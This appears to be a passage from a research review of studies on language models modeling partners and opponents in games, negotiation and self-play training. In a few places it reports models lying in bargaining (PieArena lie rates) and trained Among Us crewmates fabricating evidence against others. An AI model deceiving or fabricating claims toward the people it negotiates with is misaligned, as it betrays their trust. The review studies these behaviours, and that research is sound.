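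In Avalon, Merlin knows who is evil, as the evil players do, but is on the good side. Researchers could use this to separate the effect of having that information from the effect of trying to deceive the good side. They could compare how well a model predicts other players' suspicions as Merlin and as an evil player with the same information about sides. If it did equally well in both roles, that would count against the idea that being on the evil side draws out better opponent modeling.

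The Among Us studies could also test whether impostors can tell how much each crewmate suspects them, which they aren't told. Mirakhor's method already records these suspicion levels. If the impostor had to predict them before and after each meeting, its forecast error would show how well it knew who believed it. Researchers could compare that error with the error from always guessing the crewmates' average suspicion, just as they can compare a crewmate's role guesses with the base rate.

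## Negotiation: inferring what the other side wants

Negotiators usually know who is on the other side, but not what that side wants. Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide two items, which they can also split. Ann values the first at 8 points and the second at 2, while Ben values them at 3 and 7. Here are three possible deals:

| Deal | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of each item | 5 | 5 |
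| Ann gets the first item, Ben the second | 8 | 7 |
| Ann gets the first item and two sevenths of the second | 8.6 | 5 |

Ann and Ben both do better by trading than by splitting everything, so they share an interest in trading but compete over how to divide the gain. If Ann knows Ben's values and knows that he would settle for 5 points, she can also demand two sevenths of the second item. She then gains about 0.6 points and Ben loses 2. The same knowledge of Ben's preferences lets her both find the trade and exploit him.

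### Reading preferences from offers

In a bargaining experiment, researchers assign the preferences themselves, so they can check a model's inferences exactly, whereas in Diplomacy they can only guess what each player wants. In *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can infer preferences from offers alone.

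Four negotiating programs bargained with each other in five settings, such as buying a car or planning a holiday, for up to 20 rounds. After each of the 60 negotiations, a language model had estimated both sides' preferences, each from that side's own offers, which makes 120 estimates per model. An offer's value to one side is

value = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each *w* is the importance of an issue, such as the destination, and each *v* is how much that side likes the proposed option, such as Paris. The model had to estimate all these numbers.

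Kuru and colleagues compared eight models with two conventional programs. One, Frequentist, gives an issue more weight each time a side repeats the same option in consecutive offers, and counts early repetitions the most. If a traveler keeps asking for Paris while giving way on the hotel, Frequentist gives the destination more weight than the hotel. The other, Scientist, compares groups of offers to reduce noise.

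The researchers then ranked all possible deals by the estimated preferences and by the true ones. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is a perfect match. Conflict is the average difference between the two sides' valuations of the same deal:

| Setting | Conflict | Average of the eight models | Best model | Frequentist | Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
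| Fruit | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Holiday | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Energy | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Island | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The best language model outperformed the conventional programs in most settings, but which model was best varied from setting to setting. The average model beat both programs only in the car negotiations, so Kuru and colleagues' conclusion that language models generally outperform the programs in most settings holds only for the best models. Some models had a clearer lead in estimating how much a deal was worth. In the car setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for Scientist and 0.24 for Frequentist.

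The models lost most clearly in Island, the setting with the most conflict, but conflict may not be the reason. Island has eight issues with two options each, and both programs did better there than in any other setting, so its offers may suit a method that counts repetitions. The models also had no preferences of their own in this test, so they had no stake in the conflict and nothing to gain from correctly inferring what the other side wanted.

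The prompt also included rules for interpreting offers: early offers reflect a side's true ideals, and issues on which a side rarely changes its position matter more to it. Frequentist relies on much the same assumptions. The test therefore shows that models can apply such rules to a short record of offers, but not that they would think of the rules themselves. The prompt always used the word "opponent" for the other side, and a second version with "partner" would have been an easy way to test whether the label matters.

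### Assuming that the other side wants the same thing

When models negotiate for themselves, their own preferences seem to interfere with inferring what the other side wants. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 negotiations over five issues and gave each side a private table of points. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they did.

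The models reached a deal 96 percent of the time, but 77 percent of the deals missed the best outcome on the shared issue, about the same rate as random deals acceptable to both sides. When asked for the other side's top priority, the models were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

To find out where these answers came from, Li and colleagues gave finished transcripts to a model that had not taken part and varied only that model's own preferences. It correctly named a negotiator's top priority 67 percent of the time when its preferences matched the negotiator's and 52 percent when they were opposed. The transcripts were identical in both cases, so a model that relied on the evidence would have given the same answers. Only one model answered these questions, and others may project their preferences less.

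This projection could distort a comparison between competition and cooperation. Suppose Ben also valued the items at 8 and 2. Every way of dividing them would then be worth 10 points in total, so Ann could gain only at his expense. If she assumed that Ben wanted the same things she did, she would be right in this fully competitive negotiation but wrong in the original one, where they can both gain. She would seem to understand Ben better as a rival than as a partner, even though she had inferred nothing about him in either case.

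The models did better on a second-order question, which asked what the other side believed the model's own top priority was. They answered correctly 72.5 percent of the time, even though the other side's belief was often wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that both sides based their answers on the same conversation, so it was easier to guess how the other side read it than to work out what the other side really wanted.

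### Cooperative and competitive instructions

If competition draws out better inference, a model told to be greedy should infer what the other side wants more accurately than the same model told to be generous. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) varied these instructions in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. In this version, a rejection led to a new proposal, and both players got nothing if they had not agreed within five rounds. Six models played 2,700 games, with each player told to be greedy, fair or selfless.

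The models almost always chose strategies that fit their instructions, but greedy and selfless players ended up with less extreme shares than the researchers expected of such people. Two fair players always reached a deal, while two greedy players did so in about 94 percent of games.

In some games the models also had to reason about the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions before acting. Yadav and colleagues scored the offers, replies and payoffs, but not whether this reasoning was correct. Their study therefore shows a change in behavior, but not whether the models' inferences also changed. Since the researchers assigned the other player's instructions, they could have checked whether proposers recognized a greedy responder, and whether greedy proposers did so more often than selfless ones.

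Other studies leave the same gap. Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, found that models' success rate in negotiations was 50 to 80 percent lower without explicit instructions to cooperate. *PieArena* (2026) compares bargaining over a single price, which is zero-sum, with bargaining over several issues, where both sides can gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50 percent when bargaining over price and 23 percent when bargaining over several issues, and o4-mini's rates were 47 and 6 percent. The models could lie more about price without better understanding what the other side believes, because a negotiator with only a price to argue about may rely more on claims that nobody can check, such as costs or rival offers.

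Li and colleagues come closest to testing inference under different instructions. They told the models to be honest about their priorities in some negotiations and allowed them to misrepresent those priorities in others. The deals wasted 19.5 percent of the available value under the honest instructions and 21.6 percent under the strategic ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also measured how accurately the models read each other, but don't report the results separately for the two instructions.

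### Profiting from what one knows

A negotiator who correctly infers what the other side wants still has to use that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B bargain over ten terms of a car deal, including the price, warranty and color. They gave some negotiators a ranked summary of the other side's preferences. They ran 100 negotiations for each condition and scored the deals from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal).

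When only the seller had the summary, which described the buyer, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The buyer's gain is probably not due to chance, but the seller's loss is small enough that it could be.

The seller's written reasoning often identified the buyer's priorities correctly, as expected when the prompt lists them. Sellers then tended to move their offers toward what the buyer wanted without getting enough in return. For example, Ann might learn that Ben prefers the second item, then give him that item and part of the first. Cosentino and colleagues also had both sides name a concession and a demand before each offer, but this did not make the deals more efficient.

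A newer model did benefit from knowing its opponent. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models haggled over a single price with a program that had a hidden price limit, level of urgency and bargaining stance. Once a deal is possible, the bargaining is zero-sum.

The models stated their beliefs about the program in every round, but the frontier models' beliefs did not become more accurate over ten rounds. Accurate beliefs also did not guarantee a good price. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but earned 60 percent of the available gains, while Claude Opus 4.6 earned 69 percent with slightly less accurate beliefs.

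Zhang and colleagues then gave the models better information and measured how much this closed the gap to a near-optimal strategy. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the probabilities that an ideal observer would have inferred closed only 1 percent of the gap, while telling it the program's actual limit, urgency and stance closed all of it. Opus 4.7 could therefore exploit an opponent it knew exactly, but had trouble choosing a price when it was unsure. Its task was also simpler than the Qwen3 seller's, because a price limit shows directly how far to push, while a seller given a ranked list of preferences must still work out which terms to trade.

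Guidance can help a model use what it has learned about the other parties. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated negotiations among five parties, one of which secretly tried to prevent any agreement. The others identified the saboteur within a few games, but this did not reliably lead to more agreements unless the prompt included instructions for using their trust ratings. With those instructions, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points.

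### Forecasting a real person's reply

A negotiation assistant will often face people, who have no assigned preferences, but it can still test its understanding of them by forecasting their replies to particular offers. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) looked for direct tests of such forecasts in 113 works from 1999 to 2026. To qualify, a test had to have the system or experimenter choose the move, a real person respond, and the researchers compare that response with a forecast that took the move into account.

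Nine works measured a person's response to a chosen move in their main evaluation, and only two of these scored an eligible forecast. One was about tutoring, and the other was about people's trust in robots. Jiang and Wang also checked every experiment in the 25 papers on language models and found none that met all three conditions. The audit covers only the works they collected, so it doesn't show how rare such tests are in the field.

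Records of past negotiations can't fully replace these tests. People may make concessions when they already expect a deal, so a model could learn that concessions come before agreement without learning whether a concession would help when no deal is expected. Choosing the move at random removes this problem.

Jiang and Wang propose a one-step experiment, which they have not yet run. A system and a person negotiate until a turn fixed by a rule set in advance. The system then sends one of two prepared messages, chosen by the equivalent of a coin flip. One message concedes an item, and the other repeats the offer with a justification. Before the choice, the researchers record forecasts from three predictors:

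- The full predictor uses both the conversation and the message.
- The history-only baseline uses the conversation but doesn't know which message the person will get.
- The action-only baseline knows the message but not the conversation, so it forecasts that message's average acceptance rate.

The score is the forecast's squared error, with the outcome counted as 1 if the person accepts in the next turn and 0 otherwise. Suppose people accept the concession 60 percent of the time on average, but this person has asked for the item repeatedly. The system concedes it and the person accepts:

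| Predictor | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| History-only | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Action-only | 0.60 | 0.16 |

One reply is weak evidence, so the researchers would average the errors over many people and require the full predictor to beat both baselines. Beating the history-only baseline shows that including the move improves the predictions, while beating the action-only baseline shows that the predictor also uses the conversation, rather than relying only on the fact that people like concessions.

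A predictor that passes may still not negotiate well, because the experiment tests only prediction of the next reply. In the tutoring study, better predictions of learners' responses coincided with a worse choice of teaching policy.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which is not among the 25 papers, comes close to this design. It tested forecasts of 10,050 decisions that people made in games against language models or strategies derived from such models. A system chose the moves that people responded to, but not at random, so a forecasting model could still do well by learning which moves tend to accompany agreement.

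Shapira and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and give answers people approve of. The base model's forecasts matched people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The further-trained versions did better in one-shot games and in the first round of longer ones, before people had a history to react to. Shapira and colleagues argue that the extra training shifts forecasts toward how people should behave and away from how they do. The base models' advantage doesn't seem specific to rivals, since they also predicted better in most comparisons in a set of games that included the Battle of the Sexes, where players mainly need to coordinate.

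## Training on competitive and on cooperative games

Most of the studies so far tested models without further training, so they can't show whether training on competitive games builds an ability that a model lacked. Several teams have trained models on competitive games, cooperative games or both, but most measured game scores or general reasoning. Few checked the models' inferences about other players before and after training.

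### How self-play training works

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained small models by self-play on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The training repeats four steps:

1. One model plays both seats. On each turn, a prompt tells it which player it is, and it writes out its reasoning and then a move.
2. When the game ends, the game software gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both players 0 for a draw.
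3. The training program subtracts the average past reward for that seat in that game.
4. It then adjusts the model so that what it wrote in better-than-average games becomes more likely, and what it wrote in worse-than-average games becomes less likely.

The averages in the third step adjust for one seat being easier to win from than the other. If the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 60 percent of games and loses the rest, the average reward is 0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second, so a win counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, the models almost stopped writing out their reasoning, and their scores on general reasoning tests fell.

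The reward depends only on who won, so a model that wins by modeling its opponent well gets the same +1 as one that wins by careful calculation.

### Why rivals keep improving and partners settle

In self-play, the opponent gets better whenever the model does. Liu and colleagues compared this with training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0 to 62.5 percent as it learned to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the model won between 50.9 and 52.3 percent of games against the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier.

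Those self-play win rates don't prove that the opponent kept getting harder, because a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its earlier self. The reasoning tests are better evidence. Scores rose at first and then leveled off when the model trained against fixed models, while self-play led to larger gains.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) also found in *MARSHAL* that training against a fixed opponent produces narrower skills. A model trained against an expert tic-tac-toe program became better at tic-tac-toe than one trained by self-play, but it scored 34.9 out of 100 on a small version of Hanabi, compared with 50.5 for the self-play model.

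The game with two friends and two doors illustrates a different problem with cooperative self-play. Suppose two copies of a model each go left 60 percent of the time. Going left then succeeds more often than going right, so training strengthens the habit until both copies always go left. In another training run, the copies might settle on the right door. Each model gets a perfect score with its own copy, but the two models would always miss each other if they were paired. In hide and seek, by contrast, a hider who favors the left teaches the seeker to look there, and then the hider does better on the right.

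Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) point out in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that self-play is theoretically guaranteed to reach optimal play only in competitive games. In hide and seek, though, optimal play is a coin flip, so competitive self-play could eventually make opponent modeling unnecessary.

Researchers detect private conventions with cross-play, which pairs models from separate training runs. One remedy is other-play, in which the training program randomly relabels one partner's view of the game, for example by swapping left and right, so the partners can't rely on an arbitrary label. But according to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), other-play can leave players with no signal to coordinate on, as when they must choose between two equally good doors. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, also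 describes Fictitious Co-Play, which trains a model with partners at different stages of learning.

### What zero-sum training transfers

Liu and colleagues found that training on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. The tests mostly cover mathematics and science, and none involves another player. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7 percent.

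GPT-4.1 searched the model's games and mathematics solutions for three reasoning patterns that might explain the gains. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of solutions, expected-value calculation in 78 percent of games and 28 percent of solutions, and pattern recognition in 35 percent of games and 45 percent of solutions. In the published poker example of pattern recognition, the model infers from earlier rounds that its opponent either has strong cards or bluffs consistently. The mathematics example is about the sum of three consecutive integers. The model did some opponent modeling in the poker game, but a more general habit of looking for patterns carried over to mathematics.

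Liu and colleagues also tested the models on unfamiliar games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Truth and Deception, one of these games, the model won 49.6 percent of games before training, 82.8 percent after training only on negotiation and 79.9 percent after training only on tic-tac-toe. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information, so it gives a model little practice in working out what an opponent knows. The standard instruction-tuned version of the model won 75.5 percent. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the model getting better at following instructions and playing games in general.

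A successor, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It used language models to write 26 more zero-sum games. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned to imitate a larger model's play and then trained by self-play. Its average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5 percent after imitation and to 64.9 percent after self-play. But imitating the same larger model on logic, tracking and mathematics problems, without any games, raised the average to 60.8 percent, so most of the improvement didn't require an opponent.

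The imitation stage helped most with logical deduction (28.5 points) and with tracking changes through a series of steps (18.9 points). Li and colleagues didn't test whether the model became better at inferring beliefs.

### Comparing the two kinds of training

Yuan and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, and another copy on all three. They then tested each model on seven sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, both alone and in two systems that combine several agents. In one system the agents debate opposing answers, and in the other they cooperate. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

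| Trained on | Alone | Debating | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive training helps most in debate and cooperative training helps most in cooperation. Their results give this only weak support. Training on either competitive game led to better debate results than training on Hanabi, but poker helped as much as Hanabi in the cooperative system. The differences are also small. Poker led Hanabi by 0.8 points in debate, and because one of the seven sets has only 30 problems, a single extra correct answer on it raises the average by almost half a point.

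The models also played larger versions of their training games. In a larger Hanabi, the Hanabi model scored 33.9, the tic-tac-toe model 29.8 and the poker model 29.4. In a larger poker game, the poker model averaged 63.0 across the two seats, the Hanabi model 46.2 and the tic-tac-toe model 43.0. In both games, the model trained on the smaller version scored highest, which could reflect familiarity with the rules. Competitive training on tic-tac-toe did not prepare a model for poker any better than cooperative training on Hanabi did, perhaps because Hanabi and poker both have hidden cards.

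Yuan and colleagues give examples of what looks like partner modeling. After a hint in Hanabi, the trained model considered whether its teammate wanted it to play the card. In the cooperative system, it inferred that another agent might be unsure of an answer because that agent hadn't ended the conversation. They also report an 11.5 percent reduction in failures such as ignoring another agent's input, but for a model trained on all three games, so it's unclear which kind of game helped. They didn't test any model's beliefs about other players before and after training.

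Liao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using one negotiation game and varying only the objective, from fully cooperative to strictly competitive. Their models played against themselves and then learned to imitate their more successful games. Scores rose 14- to 17-fold in self-play and 2.5- to 6-fold with people, in both cooperation and competition. Since the cooperative gains carried over to people, the models hadn't just learned a private code. But increases this large imply very low starting scores, so the models may have improved partly by learning to complete a deal at all. The scores also don't show whether the models got better at inferring what the other side wanted.

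### Rewarding inference in hidden-role games

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to play the crewmates in a simplified version of Among Us with one impostor. They rewarded inference directly because winning is a weak signal for learning to infer roles, since a player can vote correctly and still lose.

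Between messages, the game asks each crewmate whom it would vote for. The training program uses the answers in two ways. For listening, it trains each crewmate to give the true impostor a higher probability. For speaking, it rewards a crewmate for how much its message changes the others' beliefs:

speaking reward = *B* after the message − *B* before the message

*B* is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true impostor. If three crewmates' probabilities rise from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, *B* rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker's reward is 0.6. In later rounds, impostors train on the reverse of this reward.

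With both additions, crewmates won about twice as often as those trained only on the game's own rewards. Listening accounted for most of the improvement. In this case, competition alone didn't teach models to identify impostors, and without listening, even a model that had already learned to do so soon lost that ability and voted for everyone with equal probability.

The listening training, though, teaches the model to predict a hidden role, not another player's belief. The speaking reward does depend on what others believe, but a speaker can earn it by learning which phrases tend to be rewarded. Naming a player generally made others more likely to vote against that player, and the trained crewmates sometimes made up evidence against the impostor.

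When all the crewmates trained together, they also sometimes developed a private convention of staying silent and voting out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. This won nearly every game at first but would fail against an impostor who knew the trick. Sarkar and colleagues fixed the problem by freezing one crewmate's behavior during training.

In a 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tracked how well models inferred roles as they trained on Werewolf and Avalon. In six-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 25 percent to nearly 100 percent, and role inference clearly improved. In nine-player Werewolf, the models could continue to win more often and influence others more even as their role inference became noisier. Xie and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning improved models' play at hide and seek without making their reported beliefs accurate.

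Training on conflicting goals can also make a model more cooperative. In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one model played both sides of conversations, such as a buyer and a seller arguing over a price. After this training, a GPT-5 judge scored the model higher on several social skills, especially seeking compromise. However, the reward covered the speakers' relationship and their respect for social rules as well as their goals. The training may therefore have encouraged compromise directly, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of competition itself.

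### Fine-tuning on Hanabi moves

A model can also learn a cooperative game without self-play. Ramesh and colleagues took positions from Hanabi games played by OpenAI's o3 and had a language model rate the possible moves. They then used reinforcement learning on about 6,000 of these examples to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When the prompt listed what each card could be, the model's score rose by 7.5 points, or 156 percent, which implies a starting score of only about 4.8 out of 25. When the model had to track this information itself, its score rose by 6.6 points, from about 1.7.

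A simpler version of the training, in which the model imitated games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini, raised the score by about 21 percent. Afterward, the model reliably hinted at 1s early in the game and played them, which it had rarely done before. A model can learn this sensible routine without inferring why a partner gave a hint.

Ramesh and colleagues used a guessing game to test whether the reinforcement learning had taught cooperation more broadly. Ten copies of the model each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The copies are told only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many players there are. The trained model won 73.0 percent of 200 games, compared with 61.0 percent before training. In a second set of 200 games, it won 71.5 percent, compared with 60.5 percent before training.

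The gain of 11 to 12 points is probably real, but it may come from cautious adjustment rather than partner modeling. Suppose the total is 20 too high. If all ten players lower their numbers by 20, the new total is 180 too low. A player who expects the others to react will make a smaller change, but so will one who always adjusts cautiously.

Other results suggest the training improved more general skills. The model's accuracy at answering questions about events in very long texts rose from 37.2 to 43.6 percent, and it followed instructions slightly better. Its success rate on a mathematics competition, with ten attempts per problem, stayed at 73.3 percent. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test the model's beliefs about its partners before and after training, or compare it with a matching model trained on competitive games.

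### Training on a partner's thoughts

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2Vec*, did measure beliefs before and after training. Instead of rewarding wins, they trained Qwen3-8B to predict its partner's reasoning. During training, the partner is a copy of the same model. The program turns the partner's written reasoning into ten lists of numbers taken from the model's internal activity, and the trained model learns to produce similar lists from what it can see:

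loss = 1 − average similarity between the predicted and actual lists

When the model plays, it produces its own ten lists before reasoning about its move. It no longer needs access to the partner's reasoning.

The researchers asked 300 questions of each type about Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen. Each question had six possible answers, so guessing would be right 16.7 percent of the time:

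| Question about the partner | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| What does it think you are trying to do? | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| What is it trying to do? | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| What will it do next? | 55.3% | 64.0% |

The largest gain was on the first question, which asks for a second-order belief. On a separate test about where a player would look for ingredients that were moved while it was away, accuracy rose from 74 to 88 percent after training. But the original model also reached 88 percent by taking the majority of three answers.

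The second test also needs caution because models can exploit accidental patterns in some theory-of-mind tasks. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that models could reach up to 99 percent accuracy this way, especially on belief questions that can be answered just by tracking objects. On tests without such shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning still improved theory of mind more than imitation did.

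Sivakumaran and colleagues report that training on a partner's thoughts improved play both with partners and against opponents. The Hanabi score rose from 8.9 to 11.3. In Decrypto, the model's win rate rose from 10.4 to 14.8 percent as the decoder and from 87.4 to 93.5 percent as the interceptor. However, the Decrypto training included both roles, so the result doesn't show that learning to model a partner improves opponent modeling, or the reverse.

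## How to compare competitive and cooperative settings fairly

Most studies so far have covered either competition or cooperation, and the few that covered both changed other things along with the incentive. The table compares the main kinds of study. Beliefs count as scored if the researchers checked a model's answers about what another player believed, wanted or intended, not just its predictions of that player's moves.

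| Game and study | Incentive | What the researchers measured | Baseline | Beliefs scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and seek, Xie and colleagues | Zero-sum | Payoff, forecasts, reported beliefs | Computed: true probabilities, constant guess | Yes |
| Inspection game, Sohail and colleagues | Competitive | Payoff, predicted choices | People | No |
| Repeated games, Riemer and colleagues | Zero-sum and mixed-motive | Predicted moves, regret | Computed: best play, simple learning program | No |
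| Hanabi, Ramesh and colleagues | Common payoff | Team score | People | Only in notes from five deals |
| Hanabi, Liang and colleagues | Common payoff | Team score, readings of hints | None | Yes, by a language model |
| Decrypto, Lupu and colleagues | A partner and an opponent | Interceptions, miscommunications, predicted guesses | People (not as interceptor), word program | Yes |
| Diplomacy, Ni and colleagues | Mixed-motive | Predicted orders | Computed: most frequent order, DipNet | No |
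| Avalon, Rahimirad and colleagues | Hidden roles | Wins, votes | Computed: probability program | Only through votes |
| Werewolf, Agarwal and colleagues | Hidden roles | Lies, suspicion | None | Yes |
| Bargaining, Li and colleagues | Mixed-motive | Value of deals, guessed priorities | Computed: random guesses and deals | Yes |
| Self-play training, Yuan and colleagues | Zero-sum and common payoff | Test answers, game scores | Untrained model | No |

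None of these studies scores a model's beliefs about both a partner and an opponent under the same conditions. In Decrypto, the encoder has a partner (the decoder) and an opponent (the interceptor), but Lupu and colleagues asked it to predict only the interceptor's guess.

### What else changes with the incentive

Opponents are often harder to predict than partners, so the same forecast error can mean different things. Even within hide and seek, the error of a constant guess was 0.052 in one of Xie and colleagues' test sets, 0.059 in another and 0.072 in a third, which had longer matches. A model with an error of 0.06 would beat the constant guess only in the third set. Researchers can allow for this by reporting

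skill = 1 − (model's error / constant guess's error)

The same error of 0.06 then gives a skill of about 0.16 in the third set and −0.15 in the first.

A task can also be too hard to show any difference. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put two agents in a virtual room with two boxes. One agent knew which box held money and had to either guide or mislead the other, so the room and the boxes stayed the same while the incentive changed. One tested model, the 14-billion-parameter InternVL, sent clear signals through its movement and gaze, especially when cooperating. But the second agent's choices were almost unrelated to those signals, so any effect of the incentive on how the first agent modeled the second could hardly show up in the outcome. Yan and colleagues tested only fairly small open models, so larger ones may do better.

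Players in different roles often get different information, as in Decrypto and Avalon, so a fair comparison has to give the model the same information about a partner as about an opponent.

Games also differ in how much they reward modeling the other player. Riemer and colleagues propose a way to measure this. Draw two possible opponents at random, find the best reply to the first, and play it against the second. The average regret shows how much a player loses by preparing for the wrong opponent. For rock-paper-scissors against opponents who always repeat one move, they calculate a loss of 1 point per round. The other two figures in the table follow from the payoffs given earlier for the Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma:

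| Game | Average loss per round | Share of the payoff range |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1 | 50% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 4.25 | 42.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply to all such opponents, so the game can't show whether a model tells them apart. Adding tit-for-tat to the opponents would change that.

Models have also seen many discussions of the famous games in training. A model may have learned that people alternate in the Battle of the Sexes or that tit-for-tat is a good strategy, and may use this without modeling the other player. Riemer and colleagues tested how the names of the actions affected two open models. Names with more associations helped in the first few rounds, but could later keep a model from adapting to its partner. Unfamiliar payoffs and random action names would reduce the influence of this prior knowledge.

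A model's default behavior matters most in mixed-motive games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) collected more than 800,000 decisions from 25 models in 38 games. The models behaved similarly in competitive and coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated 57 percent of the time in the final round, when the other player could no longer punish them for defecting. A model that cooperates in that round would score poorly on payoff even if it predicted the other player perfectly.

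These defaults can depend on details that have nothing to do with the game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that models most often defected throughout when they played in English, and tended to cooperate more in French. The agent named first in the prompt was also more likely to defect throughout. If a researcher always names the model first in the competitive games and second in the cooperative ones, the order alone could produce a difference between the two settings.

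Telling a model to win can improve its play without improving its predictions. Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 what the other player was about to do, and found that a prompt with more emphasis on maximizing reward cut regret by 36 percent in rock-paper-scissors, 42 percent in the Battle of the Sexes and 9 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. Better prediction can't explain these gains, because the model had already been told the other player's move. A study that tells models to win against opponents but only to be helpful to partners would partly measure the effect of that difference in instructions.

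### What an explicit model of the other player adds

Another approach is to give an agent an explicit model of the other player and see in which games it helps most. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, did this with GPT-4. Their agent writes down several hypotheses about the other player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and uses each one to predict what that player will do next. It then updates the value of each hypothesis:

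*V*′ = *V* + 0.3(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is 1 if the prediction was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis once its value reaches 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at zero rises to 0.76 after four correct predictions in a row, then falls to 0.23 after one wrong prediction.

Cross and colleagues compared this agent with PlanReAct, which uses the same planning system without the hypotheses. These are the average rewards in three two-player games, with equal weight for each type of opponent or partner:

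| Game | Incentive | With hypotheses | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors | Zero-sum | 44.9 | 12.8 |
| Collaborative Cooking | Cooperative | 518.0 | 383.7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Mixed-motive | 40.8 | 37.8 |

The reward was 3.5 times as high with the hypotheses in the zero-sum game and 1.35 times as high in the cooking game, but these ratios say little about modeling. Two equal players average zero in a zero-sum game, so even a modest gain can look huge as a ratio. In the cooking game, an agent can earn hundreds of points with a partner who doesn't help at all. A better measure would be the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves:

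share = (reward with hypotheses − reward without) / (best possible reward − reward without)

To use it, researchers would need to know the best possible reward against each type of player.

Comparing opponents within one game is more informative than comparing different games. In Running With Scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players collect their moves from a map, the agent's hypotheses about its opponent helped most when the opponent kept repeating one move. Against an opponent that always countered the agent's previous move, the agent earned 23.2 points with hypotheses and 21.1 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit in this competitive game therefore came mostly from recognizing fixed patterns, not from reasoning about what the opponent believed.

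In the prisoner's dilemma, the hypotheses made no difference against a player who always cooperated and almost none against one who always defected. This is expected, because the best reply to both players is the same. Against tit-for-tat, the hypotheses raised the reward from 42.2 to 52.5.

Each of these results is an average over only five episodes. The agent with hypotheses also called GPT-4 more often and cost about $10 per episode of Running With Scissors, compared with $4 for PlanReAct, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

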